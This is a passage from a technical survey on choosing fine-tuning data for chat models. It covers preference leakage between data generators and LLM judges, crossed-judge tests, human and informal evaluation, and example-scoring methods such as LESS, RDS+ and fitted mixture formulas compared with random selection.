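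Leakage also occurs when only part of the training data comes from a related model. Li and colleagues replaced some of the related data with human-written answers or answers from other models, keeping the total at 30,000 examples and varying the related share from 10% to 70%. The leakage score rose with that share, and they found no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared. The score also depended on the training method. It was only 5.2% when they used each generator's preferences for DPO, which is relevant when a judge also selects training data.

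Leakage was smallest on mathematics questions and larger on writing and programming. This is another reason to check a judge's ranking against tests with right and wrong answers, although those tests can't show which dataset gives better writing.

### Why leakage is hard to detect

When judges were asked whether a student model trained on their data had written an answer, none was right more than 53.2% of the time, which is close to chance. Recognition can explain why a judge prefers its own text, but it probably explains little of the judge's preference for its students' answers.

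The students' answers nevertheless carry clear traces of their training data. A small BERT classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. Rewriting the answers to remove their characteristic style reduced the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting reduced it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the score fell less, from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Leakage is therefore partly a style bias that differs between judges. A preference for markdown shared equally by every judge would distort all the win rates without raising the leakage score.

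In a separate test on human-labeled comparisons, warning the judge to be impartial did not reduce the error measure, which went from 17.8 to 18.3. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6, and a correction that used labeled examples of similar comparisons lowered it to 7.3.

### Crossing the generators with the judges

A developer can test for leakage without training any extra models. The test needs two students, trained on data from generators A and B, and judges related to each generator. Both judges score both students. Suppose the win rates against a fixed reference model are:

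| Student trained on data from | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 40% | 30% |
| Generator B | 32% | 34% |

Judge A puts student A ahead by 8 points, while judge B puts student B ahead by 4. If $S_{sj}$ is the win rate of student $s$ from judge $j$, the interaction is

$$I = (S_{AA} - S_{BA}) - (S_{AB} - S_{BB}) = (40 - 32) - (30 - 34) = 12$$

The subtraction removes any difference in quality reflected in both judges' scores, including one caused by a lucky training seed. It also removes differences in strictness, such as judge B giving lower win rates overall. The remaining interaction is the combined advantage from having a related judge. The developer can calculate it for each prompt and estimate its standard error from the variation across prompts.

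The interaction isn't enough to determine which student is better. If each judge adds 6 points to its own student's score, student A is ahead by 2 once those points are removed. If judge A adds all 12 points and judge B adds none, student B is ahead by 4. If judge B adds all 12, student A is ahead by 8. All three cases produce the same table, and averaging the two judges' scores gives the correct margin only in the first.

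A third judge, unrelated to either generator, can help separate these cases. Suppose judge C gives student A a win rate of 29% and student B 31%. If C is unbiased, student B is really ahead by 2 points, so judge A's bonus is 8 + 2 = 10 points and judge B's is 4 − 2 = 2. Averaging the first two judges' results would then have led to choosing the wrong dataset.

Judge C may have its own biases, such as one toward long answers, so blind human comparisons are especially useful when the first two judges disagree about the winner.

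### How unrelated a judge can be

*CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models on custom tasks, scores each model only with judges from other companies. A developer comparing datasets should apply the same rule to the models that generated the training data, because a GPT judge may favor a Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's answers. The student's base model also matters, but its effect largely cancels out when every student starts from the same one.

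A judge can be related to a generator even when they come from different companies. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, which now includes a lot of chatbot output, and some also train on a competitor's answers. Few disclose enough about their training data for anyone to check. Every judge is therefore related to a generator to some degree, and the inheritance experiment shows that an undisclosed link could matter.

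Adding judges doesn't necessarily solve this, because related judges tend to make the same mistakes. The results also depend on which judges are on the panel. When Awuni and colleagues replaced a balanced panel with one that included a judge from the same model family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of the pairwise results changed.

If a mixture includes data from many generators, every available judge may be related to at least one of them. It is then practical to score each ablation with at least two judges from different families and report the results separately. A data source that improves the scores from every judge is a safer choice than one that improves only the score from a judge related to its generator. With enough human labels, a developer can also calibrate the judge, which reduced family-related error by a median of about 46% in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*.

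### GPT-4 as a judge of GPT-written data

The 2023 comparison by Wang and colleagues shows how hard it is to detect leakage afterward. GPT-4 was the only judge, and several of the twelve datasets contained answers from OpenAI models. The model trained on GPT4-Alpaca, whose answers came from GPT-4, won almost three times as often as the model trained on Alpaca, which has the same prompts.

This result is consistent with leakage, but GPT-4's answers were also much longer, and probably better. Relatedness, length and quality all favor GPT4-Alpaca, so a single win rate can't show how much each contributed. The reference model also came from OpenAI, so relatedness may have helped it too.

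Comparing GPT-written with human-written data doesn't separate the explanations either. FLAN v2 and CoT did very badly with GPT-4 as the judge, but their human-written answers are also short. OpenAssistant's human-written answers are long, and it came only 5 points behind GPT4-Alpaca. Self-Instruct, which GPT-3 wrote, did about as badly as CoT. Across the datasets, answer length predicts the results better than whether an OpenAI model wrote the answers.

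Leakage could still have determined whether GPT4-Alpaca or OpenAssistant ranked higher, since a 5-point lead is small compared with the 18-point gap between judges in the example from Li and colleagues. Rescoring the saved answers with a judge from another family would test this. Separating the effect of length from that of quality would instead require answers of similar length and some human judgments.

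Some of WildChat's benefit on AlpacaEval 2 in the Tülu 3 mixture may come from the use of related models, since GPT-4 wrote the WildChat answers and GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. That relationship can't be the only influence on the score, because removing the persona data, which GPT-4o wrote, slightly raised it. Most of the persona data is mathematics and code, so it may teach little of the style that affects chat scores.

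### Evidence against a simple family bias

Some 2026 experiments found no family bias, or a bias in the opposite direction. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write 4,000 coaching examples for dental hygiene students. They fine-tuned Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on up to 3,800 of them, then had five judges score the models' answers to 200 held-out scenarios. The judges included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and, as an unrelated comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol.

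If Claude favored the style of its family's data, its scores should have risen relative to GPT's as the students trained on more of that data. The team detected no such bias under its criterion, which required a clear effect in both students. It also found no judge that favored students from its own family. On correctness, the Qwen and Granite judges each scored the other family's student slightly higher. The Qwen judge gave the Granite student 0.857 and the Qwen student 0.821, while the Granite judge gave the Qwen student 0.956 and the Granite student 0.950.

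This result is weak evidence that leakage has disappeared. All the student models learned from Claude's answers, so even the smallest training set may have taught them most of the style, leaving little further change to detect as the data grew. The judges also saw Claude's reference answers when grading correctness and completeness, which could have led all five judges to favor the same style. The team trained each model only once, and some of the Qwen student's answers ended in repeated or unrelated text.

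Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, found that a judge can give lower scores to models similar to itself. Six models rated one another's answers from 1 to 10, and the team compared each rating with the average from the other judges. Five of the six overrated their own answers, by 0.38 points on average in an analysis of the whole panel. But two judges underrated other models that generate text the same way they do. DiffusionGemma, which fills in many words at once, gave other such models 0.46 points less than expected, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which writes one token at a time, gave others of its kind 0.21 points less.

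This doesn't contradict the results from Awuni and colleagues, because models that only generate text in the same way are much less closely related than models from the same family. DiffusionGemma is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 4, yet the original Gemma showed no clear bias for or against models that generate text as it does. Two judges with the same pretraining can therefore have different biases.

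In a test by Soumik, judges choosing between Gemini and Claude answers also did not consistently favor their own family. A shared name is a good reason to run the crossed test, but a developer can't use it to work out how many points to subtract, or even whether the judge's bias helps the related dataset.

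## What people find when they read the answers

Human verdicts contain errors too, although developers often treat them as the standard that a judge model should match. People can notice faults that no benchmark covers and look up facts before deciding, but they also disagree with one another and can mistake confident writing for correct writing.

### Acceptable answers and preferred answers

In their 2023 comparison of datasets, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge and also had people read some of the answers. Eighteen researchers and students read answers to 332 instructions, all also in AlpacaEval. They saw two answers at a time, in random order and without the models' names, and could search the web. They first decided whether each answer was acceptable, meaning it did what the instruction asked, had no significant errors and did not repeat itself. Then they chose the more helpful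 answer or declared a tie.

The readers compared the 65-billion-parameter model trained on the Human+GPT mixture with three others: ChatGPT, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture, and a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written datasets. Their judgments mostly matched the automatic results. The larger model beat the smaller one, ChatGPT beat both, and adding GPT-written data helped considerably.

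The exception involved two models that nobody compared directly. GPT-4 gave the 7-billion-parameter mixed-data model a win rate of 48.6% on AlpacaEval and the 65-billion-parameter human-data model 43.4%, but people found more of the larger model's answers acceptable. Tests with checkable answers also favored the larger model, which scored 60.0 on GSM to the smaller model's 25.0.

Both rankings could be correct, because a model can win more comparisons while failing more often. Suppose model A gives plain but acceptable answers to seven of ten instructions, while model B gives excellent answers to six and wrong answers to four. If A's answers to those four are acceptable, B wins 6 to 4 even though A has more acceptable answers. The rankings could also be reversed because GPT-4 gave the preferences and people rated acceptability.

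To measure agreement, two people read each of 119 examples. They agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable and 72% of the time on which answer was better, with half credit when only one of them declared a tie. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Two people who each accepted three quarters of answers at random would agree on acceptability 62.5% of the time, and two people who picked the better answer at random would agree about half the time.

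Wang and colleagues warn that, with this much disagreement, human evaluations with few examples may be unreliable. Even 332 comparisons give a 95% confidence interval of about 5 points on either side of an even split. That margin is as large as the biggest effect that removing a group of sources had on AlpacaEval 2 in Tülu 3.

### Why style misled crowd workers

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using ChatGPT's answers, mostly from ShareGPT. For 255 prompts, 71 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority rating counted.

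The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. This figure includes ties, so it doesn't show that the imitation models won more often than they lost, but it does suggest that they were close to ChatGPT. Tests with right and wrong answers suggested otherwise. These are the scores on Natural Questions, on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
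|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad set of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad set did not improve MMLU or HumanEval scores. Adding more of this data barely changed the crowd workers' ratings, while using a larger base model improved both the ratings and the benchmark scores.

Some of the drop on Natural Questions may come from the format of the answers. The test requires an exact match with a short answer, so a correct but chatty reply can fail, and the factual set explicitly trains the model to give short answers. The team suspects that conversational training data conflicts with the benchmarks.

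Other results also suggest that imitation can teach more than style. In single-dataset runs by Wang and colleagues, training LLaMA 13B on ShareGPT nearly doubled its GSM score. It also raised the MMLU score by 7 points, but the gain shrank to 1.3 points when the prompt contained five examples, the setting that Gudibande and colleagues used. Much of the 7-point gain may therefore have come from learning the answer format.

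The imitation models learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT used a list, the base LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time, the model trained on the most data 81% of the time, and a second answer from ChatGPT 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the base model's answers and 98% of the trained model's, the same share as for ChatGPT.

In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model had to explain how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Both wrote an introduction, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was completely wrong, but a reader who doesn't know the subject could hardly tell them apart.

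GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends as the crowd workers', with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. A judge that agrees with people, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench, may therefore share their mistakes. Adding more crowd workers would not correct a mistake that most of them make. Gudibande and colleagues recommend using experts and harder prompts. They had already left out coding prompts because crowd workers could not judge the answers reliably.

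Expertise matters outside technical subjects too. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers seemed to miss nuance or context in conversations about personal troubles. They sometimes disagreed about whether a reply dismissed or validated a person's feelings, but experts judging the same conversations never did.

### Faults that informal testing finds

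Developers also test their models by chatting with them informally, which they call vibe testing. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical users. Of these, 82% had tested models this way, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. People who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually keen on vibe testing, but Hugging Face gives concrete examples of problems it can catch.

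A model trained on WebInstruct answered greetings with equations. The Hugging Face team found the problem by chatting with the model, and created a set of simple everyday conversations to correct it. In an early mixture for the later SmolLM3 model, 2,260 such conversations made up 2.3% of the examples and only 0.8% of the tokens. Hugging Face considers this data crucial for teaching small models basic chat.

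The other example is a bug in SmolLM3's data-processing code, which deleted the system message from every training example. A system message is an instruction placed before a conversation, such as "talk like a pirate". Benchmark scores looked fine, but the model ignored the personas the team gave it when they tried it. About 64% of the examples came from SystemChats, a dataset that uses system messages to define personas. The model had therefore learned from answers in the voice of, say, a vampire, without the instruction to use that voice, and tended to switch character in the middle of a conversation.

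Fixing the bug did not change the benchmark scores, so an ablation scored on the same benchmarks could not have revealed the bug. A developer who noticed the odd behavior might have blamed SystemChats and removed it, although the fault was in the code.

A few conversations can be enough to find a common fault. If it appears in a share $f$ of relevant conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ of them is

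$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

One conversation is enough to find a fault that appears every time. A developer needs 22 conversations for a 90% chance of seeing a fault that appears 10% of the time, and 230 for one that appears 1% of the time. If a developer reads 30 answers without seeing a fault, its true rate could still be almost 10%. The prompts also have to be relevant, since no number of ordinary questions would have revealed that the model ignored personas. A varied list of prompts that includes greetings, personas and long conversations therefore helps.

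Once someone has noticed a fault, an automatic test can measure it. In an earlier project, Hugging Face found that models trained only on single exchanges did not reason properly in longer conversations. For SmolLM3, the team wrote a test of whether the model turned its extended reasoning on and off when asked. The model failed to turn it on after the first exchange. Adding a new dataset of longer conversations greatly improved the result.

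### Choosing a checkpoint by scores and reading

For the Think model, the *Olmo 3* team ran SFT with several learning rates and shortlisted the candidates with the best benchmark scores. It then gave each candidate a set of informal "vibe-test" questions to help make the final choice. The final SFT model was a weighted average of two checkpoints trained with different learning rates. The team used the same questions when choosing among checkpoints after DPO.

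Using scores to eliminate the weak candidates first saves reading time, and people can then choose between candidates whose scores are too close to separate them. Across repeated runs of the same model, the team's AlpacaEval scores had an average standard deviation of 1.24 points, so a one-point lead on that test is a poor reason to prefer a checkpoint.

Informal testing also influenced the choice of data. *Olmo 3* sorted its prompts by topic and removed or reduced WildChat prompts that were irrelevant to the model, such as requests to generate images and excessive basic greetings. The model's behavior then improved on a set of test prompts the team had written to check the effect. Hugging Face had needed to add everyday conversation, while *Olmo 3* had too many greetings, so the right amount of such data depends on what the mixture already contains.

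Qualitative evidence of this kind is easily biased, because a developer who has spent weeks on a dataset will probably look harder for signs that it worked. Hiding the checkpoints' names and shuffling the answers takes almost no effort and removes much of this risk.

### Why readers disagree

People can want different things from the same answer. Itzhak and colleagues illustrated this by having a judge model compare GPT-5.1 with the smaller gpt-oss-20b on programming problems from the perspective of different users. On the original benchmark prompts, GPT-5.1 won 91% of the time for an advanced user but only 3% for a beginner. When the team rewrote the prompts to suit each user, it won 58% of the time for the advanced user and 77% for the beginner. No real beginners took part, so the experiment shows how much the criteria can matter, but not what beginners prefer.

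Averaging the votes can hide such differences. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers should study disagreement among experts, and cites earlier evidence that majority voting can erase important differences between annotators. If 60% of readers like the chatty style that a new source teaches and 40% dislike it, the developer should know about both groups.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that readers' standards have risen over time, based on blind votes in Chatbot Arena, where many models stay the same for months. An acceptability rate from last year may therefore not be comparable with one from today, so the same people should read both checkpoints' answers in the same period.

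Arena votes are plentiful, but Hugging Face warns that they favor flattery and flowery language over usefulness, and treats them as weak evidence. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's arena, warns that longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers may win even when the information is no better. Across 106 models in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), average arena scores correlated only moderately, at 0.66, with an index of benchmark results.

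Preferring an answer for its style is not necessarily a mistake. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which adjusting arena rankings for length and markdown changed the order of the models. That study could not establish whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality.

The warning about flattery applies even more strongly to judge models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), language models chose the more flattering of two answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The researchers supplied the opinions in the prompts, so these people were not judging praise of their own views. Arena voters may be more susceptible to flattery, but replacing them with a judge model could make the problem worse.

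### Which decisions merit human reading

Human rating is too expensive and imprecise for ranking every source in a mixture. Gudibande and colleagues paid raters about $15 an hour and collected 765 ratings for 255 prompts. If each rating takes two minutes, comparing two models this way costs about $380. Comparing 15 leave-one-out models with the full-mixture model would cost about $5,700, nearly the upper estimate for training them. Each result would have a margin of error of about 6 points, too wide to detect most sources' effects.

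Reading a few dozen varied answers from a model trained on each new mixture takes perhaps an hour and is nearly always worthwhile. The aim is to find faults, such as ignoring instructions or answering a greeting with equations. A developer should trace a fault to its cause in the data before removing the source.

A larger blind comparison by human readers makes sense when a judge model favors a data source that lowers scores on tasks with checkable answers or makes answers much longer. Readers should say whether each answer is acceptable as well as which they prefer, and someone who knows the subject should check the facts. A few hundred human comparisons are also worthwhile for the final choice between two mixtures with similar scores, and the developer can reuse them to correct the judge's win rates.

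## Choosing data by scoring the examples instead of retraining

An ablation needs a training run for each source, and doing a run for each of a million examples is impractical. Developers therefore try to predict how useful data will be before they train on it. They may ask a language model to rate each example, measure how much each example resembles the tasks the model should learn, or train on a few small mixtures and fit a formula that predicts how other mixtures will perform. These methods also use compute, so they are useful only if they choose better data than random sampling would.

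### Asking a model to rate each example

*AlpaGasus* (2023) had ChatGPT rate the 52,000 examples in Alpaca from 0 to 5 and kept the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5. A model trained on the smaller set beat one trained on all of Alpaca, with GPT-4 as the judge.

*DEITA* (2023) rated examples for complexity as well as quality. It worked down from the highest combined score and skipped any example too similar to one it had already chosen. After SFT on 6,000 of these examples and DPO on 10,000 pairs, Mistral 7B scored 7.55 on MT-Bench and 90.1% on AlpacaEval. Open models trained on more than ten times as much SFT data scored about the same.

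Both projects chose a few thousand examples and relied heavily on judge models to grade the result. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) used much larger mixtures and checkable tests. They had Llama 3.3 70B annotate the Tülu 3 mixture and SmolTalk, a Hugging Face mixture of about 1.04 million examples. For each example, the model labeled the task type, rated the prompt from "very poor" to "excellent", and scored the answer.

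Their first recipe kept only examples with excellent prompts and high-scoring answers. It selected 80,000 examples from samples of about 100,000 per mixture. Llama 3.1 8B trained on these averaged 48.3 across 14 tests, compared with 48.1 for the Tülu 3 sample and 48.9 for the SmolTalk sample. The filter also changed the mix of task types. Requests for information, for example, fell to 12% of the data, from 25% in Tülu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk. The team then added back 3,000 slightly lower-rated examples from the task types that had shrunk, which raised the average to 48.6.

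Applying the same recipe to the full data produced TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than the Tülu 3 mixture and 23% fewer than SmolTalk. TuluTalk had the highest average score on all five base models tested, but it beat the better of the two original mixtures by only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the published averages are 51.6 for TuluTalk, 51.4 for SmolTalk and 50.3 for Tülu 3. The results list identical scores for GPQA and MuSR, which is probably a copying error. On the other twelve tests, TuluTalk averages 54.4, SmolTalk 54.3 and Tülu 3 52.8. The recipe therefore gave about the same performance as SmolTalk with less data. The main results don't include a random mix of the two sources at the same size, so the ratings' contribution is unclear. Combining Tülu 3's mathematics and code with SmolTalk's longer conversations might have helped without any ratings.

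### When the rater and the judge are related

A rating filter can inflate the win rate if the judge shares the rater's bias. Suppose a developer filters a dataset with a model that gives higher scores to answers with headings. The share of answers with headings rises from 30% to 60%, and the fine-tuned model learns to use headings more often. If the same model, or a related one with the same bias, then judges the result, the win rate goes up even if the content is no better. *AlpaGasus* had this weakness because both the rater and the main judge came from OpenAI, although it also included a human evaluation.

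This differs slightly from preference leakage because the rater only has to select the answers the new model will imitate, not write any of them. Checkable tests avoid the problem, as they did for TuluTalk, but open-ended chat requires human readers or a judge from another model family.

### Using a judge's error reports to find data

A rating indicates whether an example looks good, but not whether a particular model needs it. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, describe a selection method that starts from the model's own mistakes. It chose 512,000 examples for the last phase of SFT for an open model from the chipmaker AMD:

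1. The model answers a held-out set of questions, and a judge compares each answer with a reference.
2. For every wrong answer, the judge writes a report that names the mistake, the missing skills and the kind of training data that would help.
3. A larger model combines the reports for each subject into search queries and gives each query a weight.
4. Each query retrieves its share of examples from the pool by similarity of meaning.

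The team did this for mathematics and code, but used random sampling to fill part of those two budgets and all the rest of the dataset. The comparison run started from the same model and used the same number of examples, 512,000, all sampled randomly from the same pool. The average score on eleven tests was 74.4 with the targeted data and 72.9 with the random data.

The largest gain was 4.8 points on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, although the searches targeted only mathematics and code. That gain could be a side effect of the chosen data or chance. Without IFEval, the average gain was 1.2 points. The method also depends on the judge diagnosing errors correctly, but reference answers make that easier than grading open-ended chat.

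### Scoring examples by their gradients

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each trainable parameter, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the parameters in roughly the opposite direction. If a training example and a target example have similar gradients, a step that lowers the loss on one should also lower it on the other. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$ on training example $z$, the change in loss on target example $z'$ is approximately

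$$\ell(z';\theta_{t+1}) - \ell(z';\theta_t) \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla\ell(z';\theta_t),\, \nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. A positive inner product means training on $z$ should reduce the loss on $z'$.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, turned this into a method for choosing instruction data. Their score is

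$$\mathrm{Inf}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar\eta_i \cos\bigl(\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i),\, \Gamma(z,\theta_i)\bigr)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model after pass $i$ of a short preliminary training run, $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate during that pass, and $\Gamma$ is the update that Adam, the usual training algorithm, would make for $z$. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the target gradient and the candidate's update. For example, if the target gradient is (1, 0), a candidate with the update (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.8, and one with (−0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of −0.6 and would probably do harm. Plain inner products favored short answers, whose gradients tend to be larger, and gave much worse results.

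The preliminary run trains on a random 5% of the pool for four passes. LESS then computes an update for every candidate and compresses each update to 8,192 numbers. It does the same for a few examples from the target test, such as five for each subject in MMLU, and keeps the 5% of candidates with the highest scores. For a pool of 270,000 examples, computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, but a developer can reuse them for new targets.

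The table shows results for Llama 2 7B. RDS, the method in the second row, compares the model's internal representation of each example's last token:

| Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| RDS, 5% | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| LESS, 5% | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| All data | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

LESS beat random selection on all three tests and beat the full dataset on one. It could also find data that doesn't resemble the target on the surface. Given a Bengali question about a passage, simpler methods retrieved other Bengali tasks, while LESS retrieved an English example that also required answering from a passage.

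These results come from selecting data and training a model separately for each test, whereas a chat model needs one mixture for everything. The score also treats each example as if it were the only one added, so two identical examples get the same score even though the second adds little. LESS therefore can't detect the kind of overlap that makes leave-one-out and add-one results differ. Researchers have also used gradients to look for examples that weaken a model's safety.

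### Comparing hidden states

Calculating a gradient for every example takes a lot of compute, so Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested less demanding methods on pools of up to 5.8 million examples. The best was RDS+, which uses the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes for each token. RDS+ averages the last layer's hidden states across the whole example, weighted by token position, and calculates the cosine similarity between each candidate's average and those of a few dozen or a few hundred target examples.

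The method selects candidates in rounds. In each round, it goes through the target examples and adds the most similar remaining candidate for each, stopping when the selection is large enough. This prevents one target with many close matches from filling the dataset. To build one mixture for several tests, the method scores each candidate for each test by its highest similarity to any of that test's target examples, then goes through the tests in rounds, adding the highest-scoring remaining candidate for each.

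RDS+ beat LESS when both chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000, averaging 46.4 against 44.2. In the LESS experiments, however, the older RDS did worse than random selection. RDS differs from RDS+ mainly in using only the last token, so an implementation detail may decide whether a method looks useful. A newer method in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) compresses the hidden states. When choosing 70,000 examples from two million, it beat RDS+ by 1.4 points and training on the full pool by 0.7, so RDS+ fell about 0.7 points short of the full pool.

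The choice of target examples matters as much as the formula. Ivison and colleagues tried using Arena-Hard prompts as targets instead of examples from the test suite. The average score hardly changed for the Tülu 2 pool and Llama 2 7B, from 50.9 to 50.4, but it fell from 76.1 to 67.3 for the Tülu 3 pool and Llama 3.1 8B. In the second case, TyDiQA fell from 72.1 to 49.4, while AlpacaEval, which a judge model scores, rose to 84.5, the highest in that comparison. A developer who checked only AlpacaEval would have thought this selection was the best.

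### Fitting a formula to small training runs

Another approach keeps the sources whole and predicts how much of each to use. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, model the loss on held-out examples from domain $i$, such as mathematics, as

$$L_i \approx C_i\bigl(N_i + k_i\,(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}\bigr)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

$N_i$ is the number of training tokens from the domain and $N$ is the total. The term $k_i(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}$ converts data from other domains into an equivalent amount of data from this one. $E_i$ is the loss that no amount of data would remove, and $C_i$ and $\beta_i$ determine the size and speed of the improvement.

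In an example with Llama 3.2 3B, the fitted $\beta$ was 0.051 for general instruction following and 0.043 for mathematics, so doubling the effective data removes about 3.5% of the reducible loss for instruction following and 2.9% for mathematics. Because returns diminish in every domain, the best mixture includes a reasonable amount of data from each.

To fit the formula, the team first trains on equal amounts of every domain, then changes one domain at a time to a third, a half, double and triple its original amount. With $K$ domains this takes $1 + 4K$ runs, or 13 runs for three domains and 25 for six. The formula has five unknown parameters for each domain, fitted to only five measurements of that domain's loss, so the curve can pass close to every point even if the formula is wrong. The useful test is whether the formula predicts good mixtures at other sizes.

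The team checked this against a grid search over 21 mixtures of instruction-following, mathematics and code data, with four models and budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens. On average, the predicted weights gave a perplexity 0.66% higher than the best mixture in the grid. (The paper's abstract gives 0.66% as the gap in loss for each domain.) At the sample size in the example, the 13 fitting runs together use about 29 million tokens, whereas 21 runs of 200 million tokens use 4.2 billion.

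*ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) predicts benchmark scores directly with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and its uncertainty for each possible mixture. After each training run, the method updates the predictions and picks the next mixture to try, which may be one with a high predicted score or one with an uncertain prediction. It can also choose to train a smaller model when that would provide enough information for the compute used.

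To support such research, the team released results from 460 runs with random proportions of the Tülu 3 sources, which took 13,119 GPU-hours. The average scores of the 7-billion-parameter models spanned about three points. The mixture with the best overall average was among the worst on HumanEval. The mixture that did best on the development tests did less well once the team included unseen tests, so a better prediction method can't make up for a poor choice of tests to optimize for.

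### Why lower loss may not mean better answers

Gradient scores and fitted loss curves are both used to choose data that makes the reference answers more probable. This favors matching the reference wording, so a model that gives helpful chat answers in different words can still have a high loss. The loss also measures each token given the reference tokens before it, but in use the model continues from its own output, including its mistakes.

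In Li, Liu and Xing's experiments on the Tülu 3 data, lower perplexity did not always come with a higher IFEval score. With the fitted data weights, Llama 3.1 70B's perplexity on held-out examples of precise instruction following fell from 2.17 to 2.06, but its IFEval score also fell, from 65.3 to 51.2. They suspect overfitting, because the new weights required more of this data than existed and the training repeated it many times. With Qwen2.5 32B, perplexity also fell, but IFEval rose from 57.7 to 61.3.

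The team found no relationship between held-out loss and benchmark scores in another collection, Orca. Orca's domains were old datasets that each contained many kinds of task, and the held-out examples were unlike the benchmark questions. Xia and colleagues likewise warn that lowering the loss doesn't always raise accuracy. A developer can use loss to narrow the candidates, but still has to train a model on the chosen mixture and test its answers.

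### Random selection at equal size

Random selection takes almost no compute and preserves the variety of the pool. *Random Selection Is Almost All You Need* (2024) tested methods in which the model scores its own training data, on pools of about a million examples. Nearly all of them did little or no better than a random sample of the same size.

Ivison and colleagues found much the same, with a few exceptions. Their comparison includes perplexity filters, two general-purpose embedding models, and IFD, which divides the loss on an answer when the model sees the question by the loss when it doesn't. A balanced random sample takes equal numbers from each source where possible, and an unbalanced one follows the proportions of the pool. The table gives the average of seven tests for Llama 2 7B. In the first two columns, each test has its own selection and model, while in the last, one model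 takes all seven:

| Selection method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unbalanced | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Embedding model (NV) | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Embedding model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
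| LESS | 44.2 | – | – |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Tülu 2 (chosen by people) | – | – | 49.5 |

For a single mixture of 326,000 examples, only RDS+ and one embedding model beat balanced random selection. The two kinds of random sample differ by three points, so a claim to beat random selection should specify which kind. Four methods also did worse with the larger pool. A larger pool contains more odd examples with extreme scores, and a filter that takes the highest scores will pick those first.

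IFD had the best AlpacaEval score in the last column, 57.4, but scored only 17.0 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, where balanced random selection scored 87.9.

Random selection beat careful human choices on the Tülu 3 pool. With 939,000 examples each, models trained on balanced random data averaged 74.7 across seven tests, compared with 73.3 for the official Tülu 3 mixture and 76.1 for RDS+. However, the tests don't measure safety, and about an eighth of the official mixture is safety data. RDS+ also had an advantage over random selection because it used target examples from the tests.

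None of this tests ratings from a strong outside model, and less evidence is available on how those compare with random selection. The natural baseline for fitted weights is a sample in the original Tülu 3 proportions. Li, Liu and Xing's weights beat it by 0.3 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 2.7 on Llama 3.1 70B and 3.6 on Qwen2.5 32B. On the 70B model, the whole gain came from HumanEval, and the original proportions did better on average across the other five tests. Giving every domain an equal number of tokens, which requires no fitting, came within 0.4 points of the fitted weights on the two larger models.

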